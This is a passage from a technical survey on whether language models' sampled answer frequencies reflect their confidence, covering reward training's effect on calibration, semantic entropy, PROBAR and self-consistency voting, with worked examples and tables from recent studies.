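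The choice of wording matters especially for models that tend to say "yes". The model in the previous section says "yes" 60% of the time whether it is asked about a claim or its negation, so the Minimal Assent Connection gives it a credence of 0.6 in each. Hofweber and colleagues accept such results because they think coherence is a standard rational believers should meet, not part of what a credence is. Their rule counts the model as an irrational believer, but the model could just as well have no opinion and a habit of agreeing. The rule does not distinguish between these two cases.

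### Matching text, guessing and reporting

Wagner and Abend (2026) make another argument against the assumption in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that people ask language models to do three different things, each of which calls for a different distribution of answers.

Their example is a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time.

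- A model that continues a story about the coin should match what people write. If writers choose heads more often than real coins do, the model might write "heads" 70% of the time.
- A model that has to predict the next toss, and that aims to be right as often as possible, should say "heads" every time.
- A model that has to report the chance of heads should say "60%" every time.

Only the last answer expresses the probability, and it does so in its content. The model should give that answer 100% of the time.

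Wagner and Abend explain that the answer frequencies would equal the chance of heads only if the training text consisted of faithful reports by people who saw how such coins landed. Ordinary text is less faithful. They cite research showing that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow banana.

If the training text consists of predictions, even a model that matches it perfectly can fail to reproduce the probabilities behind them. If a hundred forecasters each think there is a 60% chance of rain and must write "yes" or "no", all of them should write "yes". A model trained on their forecasts with log loss would learn to say "yes" every time, although every forecaster was unsure.

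*Probability matching* means drawing answers in proportion to one's credences. Wagner and Abend note that people often do this even when making predictions. As the previous section explained, it is a poor way to get answers right. With a credence of $c$, its success rate is $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. The loss of accuracy is greatest at a credence of 0.75, where matching is right 62.5% of the time and always choosing the more likely answer is right 75% of the time.

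Minimizing log loss and maximizing accuracy therefore lead a model to different answer frequencies. The table gives both measures for questions on which "yes" is right 60% of the time.

| Probability of answering "yes" | Average log loss | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.984 | 58% |
| 99% | 1.848 | 59.8% |
| 100% | infinite | 60% |

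Wagner and Abend conclude that treating generation probabilities as confidence is a category error. One of their examples is the question "When was Mark Bils born?" One model answers "March 22, 1958" and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If neither model has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, however unsure they are, and express any doubt in the wording. Wagner and Abend say that a model whose task is to give the best answer should behave this way, even though researchers often call a model overconfident when its answers are more consistent than accurate.

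Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls this "the only theoretically sound method". They acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, but think better training could fix this.

Wagner and Abend's argument shows that a model can be good at its job without sampling faithfulness. It doesn't settle how models actually behave, and the tests of base models count against part of it. Wagner and Abend expect a prompt with a few example questions and answers to move a model toward giving its best guess. Nakkiran and colleagues used such prompts, and the base models still gave each answer in proportion to its chance of being right. A likely reason is that the answers printed after quiz questions usually come from people who know them, so such text resembles the faithful reports in the coin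 example more than forecasts.

### When people disagree but the evidence does not

A split in a model's answers may also reflect disagreement among the people who wrote the training text. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with the question "Is Earth flat or round?" Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. Those frequencies would represent public opinion fairly well. If they were credences, however, the model would be assigning a 10% probability to Earth being flat, which nobody who knows the evidence should accept.

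Sampling also hides the disagreement from each user. About one user in ten would be told confidently that Earth is flat, with no indication that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that tells every user that most people think Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority think otherwise.

Disagreement among people can also make a model look less certain than it should be. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the right answer is "yes", a model that matches their answers will say "yes" in about 60% of samples, but a model that weighed the answers as evidence could give "yes" a probability close to 100%. The majority is this reliable only if people make their mistakes independently. If they all got the answer from the same unreliable website, the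 majority is no more reliable than the website.

A 60/40 split in a model's answers could mean that the model has little information about the question, or that it has a lot of information about people who disagree. One way to tell which is to ask the model what share of people believe the claim and, in a separate conversation, how likely the claim is to be true. A model that answers "about 60%" to the first question and "almost certain" to the second is distinguishing opinion from evidence. Answers can also split because the question is ambiguous and the right answer depends on how it is read, in which case more knowledge of the facts would not remove the split.

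### What reward training does to the split

Reward training, the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining, may base rewards on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. It rewards individual answers rather than a spread of answers, so a model maximizes its average reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can put much of the probability on a single output.

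Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that is best under this combined goal:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, $b$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the same formula applies whether the rewards come from human preferences or from checks of correctness.

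Suppose the starting model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any single question, the reward for "yes" is always the same. But if "yes" is right on 60% of many questions that the model can't tell apart, the average reward is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". Training then multiplies the odds of "yes", initially 1.5 to 1, by $e^{0.2/b}$.

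| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | "Yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 99% |

The model's information about these questions hasn't changed, so it supports "yes" exactly as strongly as before. But at $b = 0.05$ the model gives the opposite answer only about once in 80 samples.

In this simple case, a higher frequency still indicates a better-supported answer. At $b = 0.1$, starting probabilities of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 turn into frequencies of about 77%, 92% and 99%. But high starting probabilities give nearly equal frequencies. A starting probability of 0.8 turns into 99.94%, and ten samples, or even a hundred, are too few to tell that from 99%.

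The same calculation also works in reverse. If a model answers "yes" only 60% of the time after training with $b = 0.1$, its starting probability must have been about 0.52, so the 60/40 split would indicate almost complete indecision.

Outsiders rarely know $b$, and real training may stop short of the optimum. Rewards can also depend on things other than truth. Suppose a model starts at 50/50 between "yes" and "no", and raters give "yes" an extra 0.1 because they like agreeable answers. With $b = 0.1$, the split moves to 73/27 in favor of "yes", even though the evidence is the same.

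Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore gives a model a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty, however unsure it is.

### Measurements before and after further training

The best-known evidence that reward training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which found that training on human feedback made the model's calibration worse than the base model's. Companies have since published little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated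 cases elsewhere.

Nakkiran and colleagues filled part of the gap by running more than 650 tests on models that anyone can download, including base models and versions with further training. Many of the further-trained models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, help isolate the cause. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate good answers using the same loss as pretraining. A version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers was much worse calibrated.

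This comparison fits the log-loss argument well. Further training by imitation did not ruin calibration, so further training is not always enough to ruin it. The comparison covers only one family of small models, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but the broader set of tests supports the same conclusion.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) find a similar effect when models are rewarded for correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, they report that this training improves reasoning but makes models far too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the adjustments that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They therefore train the two separately, which preserved accuracy and reduced overconfidence in tests on math and programming.

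*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability distribution over the first token of each reply while Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, trained on rewards. The distribution steadily narrowed, so probability became concentrated on fewer tokens. Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several papers in which reward training mostly sharpened what the base model already did, and another that attributes real improvements to it.

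One comparison seems to show the opposite effect on calibration, but it probably shows what additional reward training does to an assistant, not to a base model. Matta and colleagues report that the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, in a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on human feedback. But its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. The "before" figures are identical to those the paper lists for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already had further training.

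Further training may also make a model's confidence depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The base version was already well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more from one wording to another.

Written reasoning can disrupt calibration even in a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this, because a model that must work through a math problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start. When base models reasoned before answering grade-school math problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would imply. If such a model's answers split 60/40, the majority answer could still be nearly certain to be correct. Models with further training were underconfident on those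 problems but overconfident on harder ones, so no single correction would fix both.

The researchers also tested this explanation directly. For each of several base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

### When the reading is justified

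The case for reading a 60% frequency of "yes" as a credence of 0.6 is strongest when a base model answers immediately, at temperature 1 and without truncation. The training text on the question should mostly report known facts rather than guesses or conflicting opinions. Answers with the same meaning should count together, and refusals and hedges should be rare. Rewording the question should leave the split near 60/40, and negating it should make "no" the more common answer.

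Most people use models that meet few of these conditions. Today's assistants have had reward training, many reason before they answer, and some don't let users choose the temperature. A researcher can still check calibration on similar questions that the model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If "yes" is right on about 60% of them, the frequency is a reasonable estimate of the chance that "yes" is correct on questions of that kind. If "yes" is right on 90% of them, the frequency isn't a credence as it stands, but it can still be useful after a correction.

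Even good calibration doesn't prove that the model has a credence. Keeling and Street cite other researchers' point that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. They define a credence as a state that helps explain its holder's behavior, as a person's 60% confidence in rain helps explain why she packs an umbrella. To credit the model in the running example with a credence of 0.6, one would also need evidence that the state behind its 60/40 split affects more than its answers to that one question.

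## Semantic entropy as a measure of doubt

*Semantic entropy* is a score for how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Counting answers is easy when a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", but most allow whole sentences, and a model may word the same answer differently each time. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the score, and researchers now routinely compare new measures of uncertainty with it.

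### From a set of answers to one number

A researcher samples several answers to the same prompt, often ten. Software then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other. "Paris" alone entails nothing, so the software attaches the question to each answer before comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues compared answers using DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

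The probability of a group, $P(c)$, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. Semantic entropy is then

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. (Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These answers all differ in meaning, so the semantic entropy is the same as the ordinary entropy, 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers have the same meaning and form one group with a combined probability of 0.9. The semantic entropy falls to 0.33, while the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94.

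Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore added a version that needs only counts. If $n_c$ of the $N$ samples fall into group $c$, it uses

$$P(c) \approx \frac{n_c}{N}$$

In the running example, these are just the answer frequencies. The table gives the semantic entropy in four cases.

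| Answers | Groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different wordings of one answer | One, with 100% | 0 |
| 99 "yes", 1 "no" | 99% and 1% | 0.06 |
| 60 "yes", 40 "no" | 60% and 40% | 0.67 |
| 50 "yes", 50 "no" | 50% and 50% | 0.69 |

The 0.67 for the 60/40 split equals the lowest average log loss in the previous section's example, because entropy is the average log loss of someone who predicts the next sample from the model's answer distribution. Semantic entropy therefore measures how hard it is to predict which meaning the model will express next. Treating it as the model's doubt about the question requires a further assumption, such as sampling faithfulness.

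### What the number leaves out

A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and one that answers "no" 60% of the time have the same semantic entropy. The score measures how divided the answers are but not which answer the model gives more often.

Semantic entropy doesn't measure confidence in the top answer. If the top answer has 60% of the probability and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is 0.67. If ten rivals have 4% each, the entropy rises to 1.59, although the top answer still has 60%.

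Semantic entropy also misses doubt that a model puts into words. Ten answers of "probably yes" form one group, so their entropy is 0. The same is true of ten answers of "I don't know" or of "60%", which is how Wagner and Abend think a model should report such a probability.

The sampling settings also change the result. The entropy of the 60/40 split falls from 0.67 at temperature 1 to about 0.62 at temperature 0.5 and 0.09 at temperature 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9. That top-p setting would remove the rarer answer from a 99/1 split between two tokens, reducing the entropy to 0.

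Without truncation, ten samples from a 99/1 split are unanimous about 90% of the time, and the estimate is again 0. Most of the remaining sets contain one "no", which gives an estimate of 0.33, almost six times the true value. Ten samples are enough to distinguish a nearly even split from near-unanimity, but not an answer that appears 1% of the time from one that appears 10% of the time.

### The founding studies

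Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion weights. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which asks about a passage the model can read. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy predicted whether the largest model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings on questions it got right and 3.9 on questions it got wrong. The number of distinct meanings alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

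The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging $-\ln P(c)$ over the groups, with equal weight for each group. This can greatly exaggerate the effect of a rare answer. If both answers turn up among the samples, a 99/1 split scores 2.31, while a 60/40 split scores 0.71. Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group by its probability, as in the definition above, which correctly gives the 60/40 split the higher entropy.

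Their study appeared in *Nature* and tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary math problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. P(True), a method that shows the model one of its answers and uses the probability the model gives to that answer being true, scored 0.698. The version of semantic entropy that uses only counts did about as well as the full one.

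Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy across the questions. This method also identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

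Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text was wrong, lies told to earn a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

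Confabulations are defined partly by their variation between samples, so a measure of variation naturally detects them. The more important finding was that so many of these models' errors varied from sample to sample. That could change as models improve, and all the models in the two studies are now several generations old.

### How grouping errors create or hide spread

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which compatible answers were put in separate groups, which raised the entropy. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software made two groups. This 2-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.64, almost as high as the 60/40 split.

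Semantic entropy is too low when software groups answers that have different meanings. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by one letter but name different mutations. Software that treated them as equivalent would compute an entropy of 0 for a model that switches between them.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping software against hand labels for 300 answers and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons, and small error rates can add up. If each comparison were independently right 92.7% of the time, about half of such sets would end up with at least one false extra group. The true share is probably much lower, because short answers are often identical word for word.

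Comparing only one member of each group also assumes that two answers that mean the same as a third mean the same as each other, which may not be true of vague answers. Suppose the software matches "about 1900" with "about 1902", and "about 1902" with "about 1904", but not "about 1900" with "about 1904". The three answers form one group if "about 1902" comes first, but two groups if "about 1900" comes first.

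In some of these cases, whether two answers count as the same depends on the purpose of the question. For example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as the same answer if the day doesn't matter to the person asking. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, stresses that a language model does not supply the grouping, so researchers have to choose it and then test it.

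Dixon gives the example of a model that assesses a patient. Given one prompt, it assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Given an equivalent prompt, it assigns them 0.20 and 0.40. Correctly grouping the two phrases as "urgent" gives 0.60 either way, which removes the effect of wording on the spread. But Dixon does not treat 0.60 as the probability that the case is urgent, because the figure still needs calibration. Checking the model's past answers against known cases might show that a grouped probability of 0.60 corresponds to a 0.51 chance of urgency.

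### How the method fares on newer models

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with its main alternatives on twelve open-weight models that answer questions about images. The models had between 2 billion and 72 billion weights and answered about 61% of the questions correctly. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and how much computation it required relative to generating one answer.

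| Score | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | Overall AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 11× |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 11× |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 2× |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 2× |

Semantic entropy still works on these models, but it no longer has the clear lead it had in 2024. P(True) matches it overall with less than a fifth of the compute. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) did better than every sampling-based method.

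Kernel language entropy uses the same samples and entailment software as semantic entropy, but it measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. It performs slightly better than semantic entropy, which suggests that strict grouping discards some useful information.

Seifi and colleagues found that models often repeated short answers word for word, even at temperature 1. Multiple-choice answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, and semantic entropy was often close to 0. Token entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, can still detect doubt when this happens. If a model gives one answer a probability of 97% and another 3%, ten samples will all match about three times in four, but the 3% is visible in the probabilities every time.

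None of the scores met the researchers' standard for safe use. If a system must keep its error rate at or below 20%, semantic entropy lets it answer 41% of the questions. Kernel language entropy, the best single method, lets it answer 46%.

A smaller study, *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), used semantic entropy to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. The small model answered each question five times, and the question was passed on if the answers were too divided. This gave the best accuracy in 13 of 35 comparisons, but using the small model alone was best in 11. Each comparison used only 20 to 50 questions, so individual gains are unreliable. Gemma3-1B often gave the same wrong answer every time, so its entropy stayed near 0 and the system had no signal to pass those questions on.

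### When several answers are adequate

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, object to treating varied answers as a sign of error. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so a model that gives several is making mistakes. But "What is a date?" has more than one right answer, since a date can be a day on the calendar, a fruit or a romantic meeting, and a model that gives all three has made no mistake.

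Semantic entropy cannot distinguish that model from one that gives three different answers, some of them nonsense, if both spread their answers evenly. The worse model can even have lower entropy if most of its answers repeat the same piece of nonsense, because those answers fall into one large group.

Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the probability that a model places on adequate answers, which they call PROBAR. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each of the $N$ sampled answers is an acceptable reply to the prompt. Then

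$$\text{PROBAR} \approx \frac{\text{number of adequate answers}}{N}$$

It doesn't matter whether the adequate answers agree with one another.

The tests of PROBAR used four sizes of OPT model, with ten samples per prompt. On Abg-COQA, which has ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short passages, PROBAR predicted correct answers at least as well as semantic entropy in every comparison, and usually better. It also did better on next-word prediction, where many words can be acceptable. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, it did better with three of the four models. The models' answers there differed mostly in wording, so they had less of the variation PROBAR was designed to handle.

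Grouping errors do not explain these results. Ilia and Aziz grouped the answers to 50 of the ambiguous questions by hand. Semantic entropy still did worse than PROBAR, even though PROBAR used an automatic judge that agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time.

However, their version of semantic entropy may have been weaker than the original. They divided each score by the highest value possible for the number of meanings found, so an even split between two meanings scored the same as an even split among ten. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, the number of meanings alone was a good predictor of error.

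PROBAR also benefits from the judge's own knowledge, an advantage unrelated to ambiguity. Ilia and Aziz think this is why PROBAR did better even on unambiguous questions, where it could catch errors that the model made confidently. In the running example, a perfect judge would give the model a PROBAR of 0.6 if the right answer is "yes" and 0.4 if it is "no", while the semantic entropy is 0.67 in both cases. PROBAR is the better guide to whether the model will answer well, but it can't measure the model's own doubt because it also depends on the truth.

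### Ignorance, ambiguity and many right answers

Answers can vary in meaning because the model lacks knowledge, because the question is ambiguous, or because it has many right answers.

| Cause | Example | What would remove the spread | Probability on adequate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "What is the function of the STARD10 protein?" | Learning the fact | Low |
| Ambiguous question | "What color was it?", after a story with a red book and a green book | Saying which book | High |
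| Many right answers | "Name a city in France." | Asking for one particular city | High |

LLaMA 2 Chat gave a different function for STARD10 in each sample that Farquhar and colleagues print. The question about the book comes from Abg-COQA. A model could have the same semantic entropy on all three questions.

Ilia and Aziz suggest combining the two scores. When entropy is high, a high PROBAR would indicate that the model has several good answers, and a low PROBAR that it lacks the knowledge to answer. They have not tested this. The combination also needs a judge who knows the answers, unlike iterative prompting, a method covered later that shows the model its own earlier answers. A researcher could tell an ambiguous question from one with many right answers by rewording the question to allow only one reading and checking whether the answers still vary.

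A clearly worded yes-or-no question can't have many right answers, so a 60/40 split in the model's answers needs another explanation. The obvious one is ignorance, but the model could also be reproducing a disagreement among people, as the previous section explained.

Researchers often describe these differences with two terms from statistics. According to Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more training cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and better training can reduce it. Ignorance of STARD10 is epistemic, while the spread of answers to the other two questions is aleatoric.

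Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, although they attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

That label comes from a formula that Kang and colleagues also give. Imagine many models with different weights, $w$, that all fit the training data. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of their answer distributions, then

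$$H(\bar{p}) = \text{average of } H(p_w) + I$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ measures how much the models disagree. In the formula, the average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric uncertainty, and $I$ is the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the models together answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest, for a total entropy of 0.67 nats. If each model splits its answers 60/40, all of that entropy is aleatoric by this formula. If 60% of the models always say "yes" and the rest always say "no", all of it is epistemic. Semantic entropy is computed from a single model's answers, so it counts as aleatoric under this formula.

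The formula's labels do not always match the everyday distinction. If every model is equally ignorant of an obscure person's birth date, each may split its answers 60/40 between two dates. The formula then counts their shared ignorance as aleatoric, even though the date is a settled fact that they could have learned. A model can therefore lack knowledge even when its semantic entropy is called aleatoric.

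*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief, but a model with a stable credence of 0.6 in one answer could also produce them.

### Confident misconceptions

Semantic entropy is least useful when a model repeats a common mistake. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Models learn many of these misconceptions from their training text and state them confidently.

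Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, sampled five answers to each prompt and found that semantic entropy barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both averages are very low, since one answer that differs in meaning from the other four gives an entropy of 0.50. Probes trained to predict correctness from the models' internal activations had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

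The probes had considerable help, because Cho and colleagues trained them on answers already labeled as right or wrong and had them judge answers that the researchers supplied, not ones the models had written. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, although training on several datasets at once improved the results for the larger models. On three ordinary question sets, P(True), which needs no probe, did about as well as reading the models' internal numbers. The large gap is therefore specific to questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly.

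Even so, a model may give the same wrong answer in every sample while its internal numbers contain information that could identify the answer as wrong. Cho and colleagues also found that this information can affect what the model writes. When they pushed the internal numbers of one model, Qwen2-7B, along the direction the probe had found, its error rate on TruthfulQA questions ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Random pushes had almost no effect. The experiment shows that a semantic entropy near 0 can leave out information relevant to the model's answer. It does not show that the model secretly believed the right answers, since it still got most of the questions wrong.

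## Agreement between samples as a measure of confidence

The share of samples that give the most common answer is a simpler score than semantic entropy. In the running example, it is 60%. This score began as a by-product of a method for getting better answers, and researchers now often treat it as the model's confidence.

### From a vote to a confidence score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which they called *self-consistency*. They gave a model a few worked examples so that it would reason in writing, then sampled 40 passages of reasoning for each question. They ignored the arguments and took the final answer that came up most often:

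$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and $m$ is the number of samples. The term $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if $a_i$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the samples whose final answer is $a$.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" describes sampling several responses to a question and choosing the most common answer. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US Albany, Google's PaLM 540B answered "yes" with greedy decoding. Two sampled responses included Albany, New York, in the comparison and gave the correct answer, "no". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, choosing the most common answer raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

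Wang and colleagues hypothesized that many correct lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different answers. They found that the model was right more often when a larger share of its samples gave the most common answer, and suggested using that share as an "uncertainty estimate". Other researchers have since used this share to decide whether a system should answer a question or pass it to a larger model.

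Treating agreement as a measure of confidence assumes that an unsure model scatters its answers, so its wrong answers seldom agree. Voting doesn't test this assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time. Voting can still find the right answer if the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

### Two models that are right 40% of the time

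Suppose the answer to a math problem is 18, and two models each get it right in 40% of samples. The first model's wrong answers are spread evenly over six other numbers, while the second model's wrong answers are all 24.

| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that say 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Samples that are wrong | 10% for each of six numbers | 60% for 24 |
| Winner with very many samples | 18 | 24 |
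| Winner's share | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that 18 wins with 40 samples | About 99% | About 10% |

(The last row assumes random tie-breaking.) The two models are equally likely to be right on a single sample. Voting makes the scattered model almost always right and the concentrated model usually wrong, yet the concentrated model gets the higher confidence score.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier" because it strengthens whichever answer is most common. In its tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, 6.6% of the problems had the right answer among the samples, but a wrong answer appeared more often.

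A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong samples all agree with each other. In the running example, a majority vote over enough samples will return "yes" whether or not "yes" is right.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out when a large share does guarantee a right answer. Let $P$ be the probability that a sample is right and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong answer. They call a model's errors diffuse at level $L$ if

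$$\beta \le \frac{1 - P}{L}$$

The right-hand side is at most $1/L$, so any answer with a probability above $1/L$ must be right. The scattered model has an $L$ of 6, so any answer with a probability above 17% must be right. The concentrated model has an $L$ of 1, so its answer can be wrong even when every sample agrees on it.

Calculating $L$ for a question requires knowing the right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it for three open-weight models that can read images, using charts they had generated from known data. When a model's most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. Since these are medians, about half of such cases would need a higher threshold.

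They also prove that the winning share in a small set of samples is too high on average, because chance partly determines which answer wins. The effect is large for a model split 50/50 between two answers. In ten samples, the more common answer has an average share of 62%.

### How often a confident majority is right

The premise holds well enough on many questions for agreement to be useful. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested up to nine open-weight reasoning models on each of five sets of math and factual questions. They scored each answer by the share of 100 further samples that agreed with it. This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points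 for agreement and 27 for stated confidence.

The gap for agreement was about 4 points on math but 14 on factual questions. This may be because calculation mistakes can produce many different numbers, while a common misconception leads everyone who shares it to the same answer.

Agreement was a much worse measure of confidence in a test on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant drew 50 samples per question.

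Ding calculated the rank correlation between the size of the majority and whether it was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). This fits the premise that agreement is more informative when errors can scatter, since AIME has about a thousand possible answers and a GPQA question has only three wrong options.

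GPT-4.1 reached agreement of 80% or more on 77% of its GPQA results. Its majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall, which implies that it was right in roughly a third of the remaining cases. Agreement therefore carried some information, but anyone who treated the agreement rate as the probability of a correct answer would have been badly overconfident.

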